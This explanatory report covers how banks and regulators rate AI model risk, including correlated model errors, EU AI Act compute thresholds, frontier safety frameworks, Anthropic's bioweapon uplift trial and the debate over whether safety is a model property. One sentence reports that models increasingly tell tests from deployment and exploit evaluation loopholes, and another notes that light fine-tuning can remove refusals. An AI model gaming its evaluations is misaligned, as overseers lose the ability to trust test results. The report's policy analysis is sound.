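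If the failures are independent, the chance of exactly *m* failures is the number of ways to choose *m* uses out of 100, multiplied by 0.01ᵐ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵐ. Adding this up from *m* = 10 to *m* = 100 gives a chance of roughly 8 in 100 million that ten or more uses fail. If instead all the uses rely on one component that fails everywhere at once, the chance that all 100 fail is 1%.

| | Independent failures | One shared component |
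|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| Chance of a year with no loss | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of losing 10 units or more | About 8 in 100 million | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of losing more than 5 units | About 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 100 |

A bank that set aside five units to cover its losses would almost always have enough in the independent case. In the shared case, it would fall 95 units short about once a century, probably after decades without any loss.

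Even a small amount of sharing makes large losses much more likely. Suppose about a tenth of each use's risk comes from a shared component, which has a 0.1% chance per year of failing everywhere, and the rest is independent. Each use still has a 1% chance of failing, and the expected loss is still one unit. But the chance of losing ten units or more is now about 1 in 1,000, some 13,000 times as high as when all failures were independent. To estimate this chance, a bank has to know how much its uses share, which matters much more than whether each use has a 1% or 2% chance of failing.

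Sharing also has benefits, because a bank can test one component far more thoroughly than a hundred, and a single repair protects every use. If better testing cut the shared component's chance of failure from 1% to 0.1%, the expected loss would fall from 1 unit to 0.1, and the bank would be better off on average than with a hundred separate components. But it would still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100 units in a year, and whether that risk is acceptable depends on whether the bank could survive the loss.

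In the illustrative tiers, each of the hundred uses might be immaterial, so all of them would be in Tier 3 and nobody would examine the component they share. A bank could address this by recording in its list of models which component each use relies on, then rating that component on the combined exposure of all its uses. This fits SR 26-2, which says an effective list should contain enough information to manage risk in aggregate. No bank can do the same for the whole industry, because only the vendor or a regulator could find out how many of its competitors have bought the same model.

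### Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

Banks can reduce shared dependence by buying from several developers. This helps less when the developers' models fail in the same cases, and studies of language models suggest that they often do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the mistakes of 349 models on one public set of test results, 71 models on another, and 20 models that rated résumés. For the first two groups, the researchers measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both had answered incorrectly. Pairs agreed substantially on these questions, and pairs with shared characteristics agreed more. Two related Llama models from Meta gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

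A more troubling pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, came from different companies, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. On about 22% of all the questions, both models were wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. A bank that used one model to check the other, and investigated only when they disagreed, would have caught about one in 770 of their joint mistakes.

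*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models in the study got wrong, out of more than 12,000 in the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. Each question had nine wrong answers. If the models had picked among these at random, the most popular one should have attracted about 23% of the models. The actual share was spread fairly evenly from 23% to 100%, so on some questions every model gave the same wrong answer. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the test, since models that agree on a correct answer would all be marked wrong if the answer key were wrong.

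Developers have since replaced the models in both studies with much better ones, which make fewer mistakes to share. The remaining mistakes may be no more independent, though, because *Correlated Errors* found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Multiple-choice tests also differ from banking tasks. They show that two models can misjudge the same case, which matters most when one checks the other or when several lenders assess the same applicant, but they don't measure how often a hundred different uses would fail in the same year. To estimate that, a bank would also need to consider more ordinary causes, such as an outage at a developer or a faulty update.

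### Generative AI outside the guidance

SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, such as a conventional machine-learning model that estimates defaults. The agencies exclude generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because they say such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to rely on their general risk management for these tools instead.

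The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, said the agencies planned to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. CRA still described that request as planned in July, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it as of early December.

There is a reasonable case for the exclusion, because much of SR 26-2 assumes that a model produces a number that a bank can later compare with what happened. A summary of a loan file can't be checked that way. The American Banker article agrees that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing careful projects, but it distinguishes removing a framework that doesn't fit from failing to replace it. It expects examiners to keep asking how a bank tests and monitors these tools. It also points out that when several agents work on one process,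 each may use the previous one's output, so an error can spread along the chain.

Regulators have since filled some of the gap with documents for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In November, the OCC (2026) published a framework that calls AI "super intelligence", in line with a recent executive order. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new expectations for banks but gives them a good idea of what examiners may ask.

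The OCC framework suggests that banks classify each use by its potential consequences, how much agency they give the system, and how closely people oversee it, rather than by technical sophistication. It notes that a simple rules-based agent authorized to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Morrison Foerster lists further factors, including whether a decision can be reversed, what the system has permission to do, and what else depends on it.

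The materiality half of SR 26-2 carries over to generative AI fairly easily, because a bank can judge what a tool is for and how much depends on it without understanding how it works. Inherent risk is harder, since the bank may know little about the model's data or design. The OCC's framework gives aggregate risk less attention than SR 26-2 does. A bank may report on concentrations of AI use, but the OCC says it isn't implying any requirement to aggregate AI risk. A bank that used one language model in fifty processes could therefore classify all fifty and never rate its dependence on the model itself.

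## How foundation models are rated: training compute, capability and use

Governments and developers now rate foundation models mainly by training compute, capability and use. Laws in the EU, California and New York single out models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Developers test a model's capabilities to find out whether it could help someone cause a catastrophe. The EU also classifies finished products by their use. Training compute is the same in every product built on a model, and developers usually report capabilities as if they were the same too, but use depends on the integrator.

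### Counting operations

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks to society, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. *Article 51*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, gives the rule for classifying these models, as it stood after the July 2026 amendments. A model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers).

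Analysts usually estimate the total with a simple rule:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

Meta published both numbers for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which it released in 2024. It had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

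6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is almost four times the EU threshold, but well under the one that California and New York chose.

| Law | Compute threshold | Further test | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None, but the Commission can add other models | Meet the duties for models with systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million, for the fullest duties | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
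| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the compute estimate should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each. Its estimated training compute is therefore 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all the parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ and put the model in the wrong class.

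### What compute is good for

A developer can work out a model's compute before training starts, when there is nothing to test yet. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) attribute the popularity of such technical measures to how easy they are to define and measure, but argue that they are often poor proxies for the many harms that different applications could cause. Compute does not indicate whether a customer will use the model for advertisements or for medicine doses.

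Training compute is also becoming a weaker guide to capability. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Some of these, such as further training for particular tasks, still count towards the EU total. But a model can also do better by using more compute on each answer, which the EU total doesn't include.

As training methods improve, developers can also reach the same capability with less compute, so an equally capable model may fall below a fixed threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a developer could match Llama 3.1 two years after its release with about 0.95 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the EU threshold.

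The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that the Commission must adjust the threshold when technology makes this necessary. The direction depends on the aim. The threshold should rise as developers use more compute if it is meant to cover only the most advanced models, but fall as training becomes more efficient if it is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger. Recital 111 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, but a single number is unlikely to predict all three well.

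Compute therefore works best as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. The Act partly uses it this way, since a provider whose model crosses the threshold may argue that the model does not pose systemic risks.

### Adding the number of users

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists seven criteria for it to consider:

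- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or a stand-in such as cost or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences
- results on capability tests, including how independently the model works and what tools it can use
- its impact on the EU market through its reach
- the number of registered end users

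The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Annex XIII sets no such threshold for end users. Reaching 10,000 business users doesn't by itself determine the model's classification, because reach is only one of the criteria.

This presumption is the closest EU law comes to the weighted sum of harms over all of a component's uses, but it counts the uses without weighting them. A model with 12,000 marketing firms as customers would meet the presumption, while one with only 40 makers of hospital software as customers would not, even if they supplied thousands of hospitals. Registered users are also hard to count when anyone can download the model, because integrators may never register with the developer.

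### How developers define a dangerous capability

Developers publish their own thresholds in frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the logic they should follow. A developer first decides how much risk it will tolerate, expressed as a probability and severity of harm. It then chooses a measurable sign that the risk is rising, such as a test score, and pairs it with a level of protection the developer must reach if the score crosses a threshold. If it cannot reach that level, it should pause. Risk modelling, which traces how a capability could lead to harm, should justify each pairing.

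Most frameworks state thresholds in words. OpenAI's, for example, sets its "High" threshold for biology at meaningful help that lets a novice with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. A threshold like this contains an assumption about the deployment context, because it specifies who is using the model and what they already know.

These documents began as voluntary promises but now have some legal force. Under SB 53, a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose final text came out in July 2025, to show how they meet their duties. The Code asks them to define measurable tiers of risk, mainly in terms of capabilities, and at least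 one of the tiers has to be higher than the model has reached. It names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission presents the Code as comparable to an official technical standard. But only a standard would give companies a legal presumption that they comply, and the Commission has not yet requested one for general-purpose models.

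### Testing for the worst plausible use

A CVSS analyst imagines the worst reasonable product that someone could build around a library. Model evaluators try to build a version of such a product around the model. This work, called elicitation, aims to bring out the most that the model can do.

Evaluators start with better prompts and many attempts at each task. Suppose a model completes a difficult step 5% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A test with one attempt would probably record a failure, but an attacker who tried 50 times and could recognise a correct answer would probably find one.

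Evaluators also give the model tools, such as web search or a place to run programs, and software that lets it plan and check its work over many steps. They may train it further on the kind of task being tested. They often use a version that doesn't refuse requests, because when the ordinary model declines to answer a dangerous question, they don't learn what would happen if someone got around the refusal.

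Evaluators have to judge how much effort to put into drawing out a model's capabilities. Under the Code of Practice, they should match the elicitation that realistic attackers could manage and give the model the kind of tools it would have in actual use. Too little effort makes the model look safer than it is, while too much could measure what only a wealthy government could do, which is the wrong test for a scenario about an amateur.

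If a model fails an easy test despite serious elicitation, it probably can't do the harder real-world task. Passing is much weaker evidence that it can, because the test may leave out the most difficult parts. Wang and colleagues point out that capability tests often don't resemble the work people do with models.

A model's failure to show a dangerous capability in testing has become less reassuring. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

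### From a threat scenario to a rating

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a developer gets from a scenario to a rating. Anthropic has since revised its framework and released much stronger models, but the case is useful because the company published each step:

1. **Scenario:** Someone with ordinary scientific training uses the model to help make a biological weapon.
2. **Threshold:** Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy asked whether the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use such weapons. If so, Anthropic had to apply a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3.
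3. **Test:** In one of several evaluations, participants drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. Graders then scored the plans.
4. **Result:** The average score was about 25% with the internet alone and 63% with Claude Opus 4, roughly 2.5 times as high.
5. **Rating:** Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied the Level 3 safeguards as a precaution. These included filters for dangerous biological content and stronger protection against theft of the model.

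Participants who used Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, scored about 42%. Anthropic put that model under the lower Level 2 safeguards. The two ratings thus depended on both the measurements and a judgement about how much help was too much.

The rating also isn't an estimate of expected harm. The trial tested planning, and an attack would take much more than that. If an attack requires three independent steps and the model makes success at one of them 2.5 times as likely, the chance of completing all three also rises by a factor of 2.5. If the model helped equally with every step, the chance would rise by a factor of about 16. Estimating yearly harm would also require some idea of how many people might try, how much damage they could do and how often the safeguards would stop them.

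Anthropic's caution was not unusual. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. This is sensible when the possible harm is so large, but it means a high rating can reflect either evidence of danger or a lack of evidence of safety. The same can happen when a software flaw is vaguely described.

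### How reviewers score the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, which the researchers call the "peer ceiling".

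| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks, including risk modelling | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Identifying and analysing risks matters most for the quality of a rating, but companies' median and top scores are lowest in these areas. Most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Even a careful test may therefore measure a model against a threshold that nobody has tied to a stated level of risk.

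The review assessed only what the companies had written, without examining what they did. A company that kept excellent risk models private could score badly. The review also gave credit for any relevant commitment, regardless of its quality, and scoring involved judgement.

Developers commonly respond to such criticism by pointing out that the science is young and that their commitments must change as they learn. Google DeepMind, for example, called its framework exploratory when it introduced it in 2024 and expected it to evolve significantly. Stelling and colleagues partly agree, suggesting that low scores may be natural for a new field and that vague language may be pragmatic when so much is uncertain.

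That is a fair defence of the low scores for risk analysis, where even the peer ceiling is only 39%. It doesn't work well for governance, because the companies could copy established practice from other industries or from one another. It also doesn't explain why some companies weakened their commitments without a clear justification, as the review found. Several companies measure risk relative to what competitors have released, so a model could get a better rating because a rival had released something dangerous. The review warns that this practice could lower standards across the industry.

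### High-risk uses in the EU

The AI Act's rules for finished products ignore training compute. A product can become a "high-risk AI system" in two ways.

The product safety route covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, if the law requires a third party to assess that product. Annex I lists the relevant laws, which include those on medical devices. Hospital software that recommends doses would normally count as a medical device that needs outside assessment, so it would be high-risk.

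The other route is a list of uses in Annex III:

- biometric identification and related uses
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit scoring and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

A product on this list can still fall outside the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Its provider makes and documents this assessment, and registers the product.

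The amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the product safety route. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The classification therefore depends on the consequences of a failure as well as on the label the provider chose. The amendments also moved machinery to a separate regime, so a factory robot will mostly follow machinery law. The Commission has to add AI requirements to that law.

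The provider of a high-risk system must assess its risks in context. Article 9, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider to consider the system's intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The provider must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds it set beforehand to suit that purpose, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. This resembles the reasonable worst case in CVSS, but the provider applies it to one product.

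Most of these rules are not yet in force. The European Parliament and Council postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, Garrigues's examples being education and employment |
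| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI under the product laws in Annex I |

Products already on the market when the rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030. Many AI products receive a new underlying model every few months, so how long their exemption lasts will depend on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change in design.

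### Who has to tell whom

When a company builds a general-purpose model into a high-risk system, it becomes the system's provider and carries the main duties. The model's developer keeps its duties for the model. A hospital that uses the system is a deployer, with lighter duties such as following the instructions and overseeing the system.

A deployer can also become a provider by putting its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or repurposing another system for a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). A hospital that turned a marketing assistant into a dosing tool would take on the provider's duties.

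The model's developer already has to give integrators enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. The required documentation covers matters such as the model's intended tasks, the systems it can be integrated into, its acceptable-use policy and its training data. The developer doesn't have to include failure rates for a specific job, such as calculating doses for patients with failing kidneys.

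Once the high-risk rules start, the 2026 amendments will also require a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. A developer that lets anyone download its model may not know who integrates it, so it is unclear how the two sides would make such an agreement.

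If someone turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider has to share documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow access for testing. Regulators will be able to fine companies that break either rule. However, the original provider doesn't have to share anything or allow access if it has clearly ruled out such a change. This exemption is reasonable for a company that never intended its marketing tool to be used in a hospital, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to rule out high-risk uses by default. An integrator that went ahead anyway would then have the least information about the most dangerous use.

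### When a modified model gets a new provider

An integrator that trains a general-purpose model further might also become the provider of a new model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

Few integrators will come close. Suppose a company trains Llama 3.1 further on 100 million tokens of medical text. By the same rule as before, this takes:

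6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations

The result is about 50,000 times too small to make the company a model provider. If the product is high-risk, the company is still responsible for it.

The rule spares thousands of small companies from duties designed for AI laboratories, but it measures the work put into a change rather than its importance. A small amount of further training can remove a model's refusals. Someone who did this to a downloaded model and published the result would change its risk considerably while staying far below the threshold.

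### One model in four products

A hypothetical developer trains a model using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the same compute as Llama 3.1. The EU presumes the model has systemic risk, but California and New York do not count it as a frontier model. The developer tests it thoroughly and finds that it gives novices little help with weapons or cyberattacks, so the model receives a low capability rating. Four companies then build products with it.

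| Product | EU class by use | High-risk rules start |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that drafts advertisements | Not high-risk | Never |
| Software that ranks job applicants | High-risk, under Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| Hospital software that recommends doses | High-risk, as a medical device | August 2, 2028 |
| A general chatbot that a patient asks about a dose | Probably not high-risk | Never |

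The compute and capability ratings are the same in every row. Only the classification by use distinguishes the advertisement from the hospital dose, and it does so well.

The chatbot is the difficult case. Its provider never intended it as a medical device, and a patient asking a question at home isn't a deployer under the Act, whose definition excludes personal use. But people ask chatbots about medicines, and in the tests of over-the-counter painkiller questions, some models approved many doses they should have refused.

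If ten million people each ask the chatbot one question about a dose in a year, and 0.1% of them receive and follow a dangerous answer, that would be 10,000 people. The capability tests would not reveal the problem, because they measure whether the model can help with weapons and cyberattacks. California's SB 53 would not treat it as catastrophic even if the model were large enough to be covered, because the law counts only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

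The EU's duties for systemic risk might help, because the developer has to consider effects on public health. But dosing errors are not among the Code's four named risks, so the developer would have to identify the problem on its own. If the developer had trained the model with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, it would not have that duty unless the Commission designated the model. Other laws, such as those on defective products, might still apply after someone was hurt.

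If forty companies built hospital dosing software on the same model, each could reasonably judge the remaining risk of its own product acceptable, but a shared fault could still affect every hospital at once. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* recommends that model developers check whether correlated failures across high-stakes fields could cause severe or catastrophic harm. The profile is voluntary, and a developer that followed it would first have to find out that the forty products existed.

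## Can a model be rated apart from the systems built on it?

A rating based on compute or capability applies to the model itself, so a model gets the same rating whether it is used in a marketing tool or a hospital's dosing software. That makes sense only if a model has some level of risk apart from the products that contain it, and some researchers think it mostly doesn't. If they are right, testing a model before release can't show that it is safe, and developers and regulators should put much of that effort elsewhere.

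### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), set out the case against rating models alone. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether a request is harmful often depends on who makes it and what they will do with the answer.
2. The model usually has no access to this information, and an attacker can keep the incriminating part out of the conversation.
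3. The developer therefore has to choose between a model that refuses a whole class of ordinary requests and one that helps some attackers.
4. So, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the context in which people will use it.
5. Defences against misuse should therefore sit mainly outside the model, especially in the places where attackers use its output.

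Their clearest example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file. The harm is in the file, which the attacker never shows to the model. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, which would also stop marketing firms from using it. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses are better defences, and they work equally well against emails that people write.

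Disinformation raises the same problem. A propagandist could use a model that never writes anything false to summarise news stories, then add misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and other failures. They also accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, and that developers should train models to refuse to produce it.

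### O'Keefe's reply

In May 2024, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe agreed with many of these points in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* but rejected the general conclusion. He argued that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model, while others belong in the system or the deployment context. He wrote that deciding which is which takes skill, and that blanket statements excluding either kind are unhelpful.

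This is easy to accept, but it doesn't tell a developer which measures belong where. The original argument also conflates two questions. Its first three steps are about whether a model can distinguish good requests from bad ones, while the fourth is about whether people can rate the model. A model that cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster can still be rated, because a rater can add up the harm over all its uses or take the largest plausible value, as CVSS analysts do for a library. The rating's usefulness depends on how much the harm varies between contexts.

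### Phishing, weapons and downloadable models

A short calculation shows when a developer should refuse a whole class of requests without knowing who is asking. Let *q* be the share of the requests that come from attackers, *H* the average harm from answering an attacker, and *B* the average benefit from answering anyone else. Refusing everyone is better than answering everyone when:

q × H > (1 − q) × B

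The figures below are invented. The $100 million stands for a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that costs $10 billion.

| Request | q | H | B | Harm per million requests | Benefit per million requests | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A persuasive email | 1 in 10,000 | $500 | $1 | $50,000 | About $1 million | Answer |
| Detailed help with a dangerous pathogen | 1 in a million | $100 million | $20 | $100 million | About $20 million | Refuse |
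| The same help, for vetted scientists | 1 in 100 million | $100 million | $20 | $1 million | About $20 million | Answer |

In every row, the model has no information about who is asking. That is a good reason not to rely on refusals for emails, but refusing everyone is still the better choice for the pathogen because the possible harm is so large. The last row shows the value of learning more about the user. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a system that gives answers that could help an attacker only to verified users.

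Narayanan and Kapoor were sceptical about the danger from pathogens. They pointed out that the information was already on the internet and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing the organism and spreading it. Most of the questions involved would concern ordinary biology, so the only sure way to keep a model from helping would be to have it refuse all bioengineering requests.

But a developer doesn't need to be sure, because refusing the most dangerous requests lowers the expected harm even if an attacker can still get general help. The point about laboratory work is stronger, because it suggests that *H* may be small. Whether *H* is small is a question of fact, and the answer can change as models improve. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, Claude Opus 4 already helped people write much better plans for acquiring a weapon, though this doesn't necessarily mean it would help them carry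 out those plans.

Attackers can also choose which product to use. If 1,000 products pass their users' questions to the same model, and 999 of them filter out dangerous questions, an attacker can look for the one that doesn't. A hospital patient can't choose the product, so the risk of a wrong dose depends on which one the hospital uses. A worst-case rating of the model is therefore more informative about deliberate misuse than about mistakes.

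In the third case, anyone can download and alter the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) sorts the ways of limiting a model into three layers. Developers can control the training data, change the model's weights or internal representations, or add guardrails around its inputs, outputs and actions after deployment. The paper recommends combining the layers because each fails in different ways when used alone.

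A downloaded file includes only the first two layers. The developer can't vet the users, watch their requests or make them keep a filter, and a small amount of further training can remove the model's refusals. A rater should therefore assume that someone will use the model without its refusals. This makes a capability rating more important for a downloadable model, since capability is most of what the developer still controls. O'Keefe's position suits this developer, who has to take any precautions before release. Everyone else is in the situation Narayanan and Kapoor describe and can only protect the places where an attacker would use the output.

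### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues describe a similar divide between two professions. In what they call downstream safety, traditional engineers start from a hazard in a known setting, such as a syringe pump that delivers drugs at the wrong rate, and work back to the faults that could cause it. In upstream safety, AI developers test what a model can do before they know where others will use it.

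McDermid and colleagues suggest that the dangerous capabilities on developers' lists most resemble what engineers call "particular risks", where one failure can have far-reaching consequences. Their example is an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts the power, hydraulic and fuel lines. In engineering terms, the capabilities themselves are neither hazards nor failures. A model that can acquire computing resources on its own might use them for a cyberattack, to search for signs of cancer or to make pictures of cats. On the downstream view, nobody can assess the benefit or the risk without knowing the application.

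The same difficulty affects safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment, so strictly speaking, a model on its own can't have one. Researchers have still adapted the idea to AI. Their building blocks include "inability" arguments, that the model cannot cause unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting, and "control" arguments, that existing measures prevent such outcomes.

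If a model is too weak to help with a particular kind of misuse, it can be rated safe from that misuse wherever people use it. This inability argument fails once the model is capable enough, and its developer then has to rely on controls, which can differ from one product to the next. That makes it much harder to give a strong model a single level of danger.

Wang and colleagues make a related argument about regulation. They warn of the "framing trap", a term that Selbst and others coined for evaluating a technology without the people and institutions around it. Their example is SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could reasonably cause or materially enable critical harm. They object that such harms come from combining a model with an application, so developers who test the model alone may misjudge where harms will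 arise. As a result, they argue, rules for the model tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

They would still allow rules based on a model's technical properties if three conditions hold:

- Rules about uses and consequences are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
- The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
- The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

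Help with starting a pandemic could plausibly meet all three, because punishing someone afterwards would not undo the damage. Phishing does not meet the first, since a government can prosecute fraud whatever software the fraudster used. Wang and colleagues' position is therefore fairly close to O'Keefe's, although they treat technical rules as a last resort.

### Marginal risk

A model adds less danger if attackers already have something just as good. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend assessing a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that from existing models and other technology. For a component *c* in context *k*:

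marginal risk = harm with *c* − harm with the best available alternative

*H* should also be a marginal figure in the calculation about refusals. If fraudsters could write equally persuasive emails without the model, refusing their requests would prevent almost no fraud.

Rating marginal risk is demanding because the rater has to name the alternative, allow for existing defences, and treat each kind of misuse separately. Under a framework that Narayanan and Kapoor helped to develop, the marginal risk from openly available models was low for automatically detecting software flaws but substantial for making sexual images of people without their consent, so a single rating for both would have been wrong.

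The rating also needs a date. The low figure for software flaws was a judgement about the models of early 2024. In June 2026, Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 and said in its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that without safeguards, others could misuse the model's capabilities in areas like cybersecurity to cause serious damage. Both statements may have been right when they were made.

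The choice of baseline can hide a gradual rise in risk. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of success without AI, and each of five successive models raises that chance by two percentage points. The fifth model adds only two points compared with the fourth, but ten compared with having no AI, doubling the chance to 20%. The smaller figure is relevant to a developer deciding whether its own release will make things worse. A regulator responsible for the whole industry also needs the larger one, particularly because several developers already measure risk relative to what their competitors have released.

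### The same model with different software around it

Capability test results also depend on integration. A model is tested through a harness, the software that determines which tools it can use, what information it keeps between requests and how it handles long conversations. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of unfamiliar games without instructions, shows how much the harness can matter. An AI agent has to work out both the rules and the goal of each game.

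In July 2026, OpenAI reported that enabling two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). One setting kept the model's reasoning between steps, and the other summarised old material instead of cutting it off. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the model had scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action.

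ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses. The standard harness gave every developer's model the same minimal interface and let it carry forward only the notes it wrote. The adapted harness kept Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

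| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

This is close to a controlled experiment, since the model and the effort setting are the same across each row. The effort setting also barely mattered in the adapted harness, where scores spanned about 3 points, compared with 45 in the standard one. Extra spending doesn't explain the difference between the harnesses, because the adapted runs cost less at every effort level. However, the adapted harness both retained reasoning and condensed conversations, so we can't tell from these results which change mattered more.

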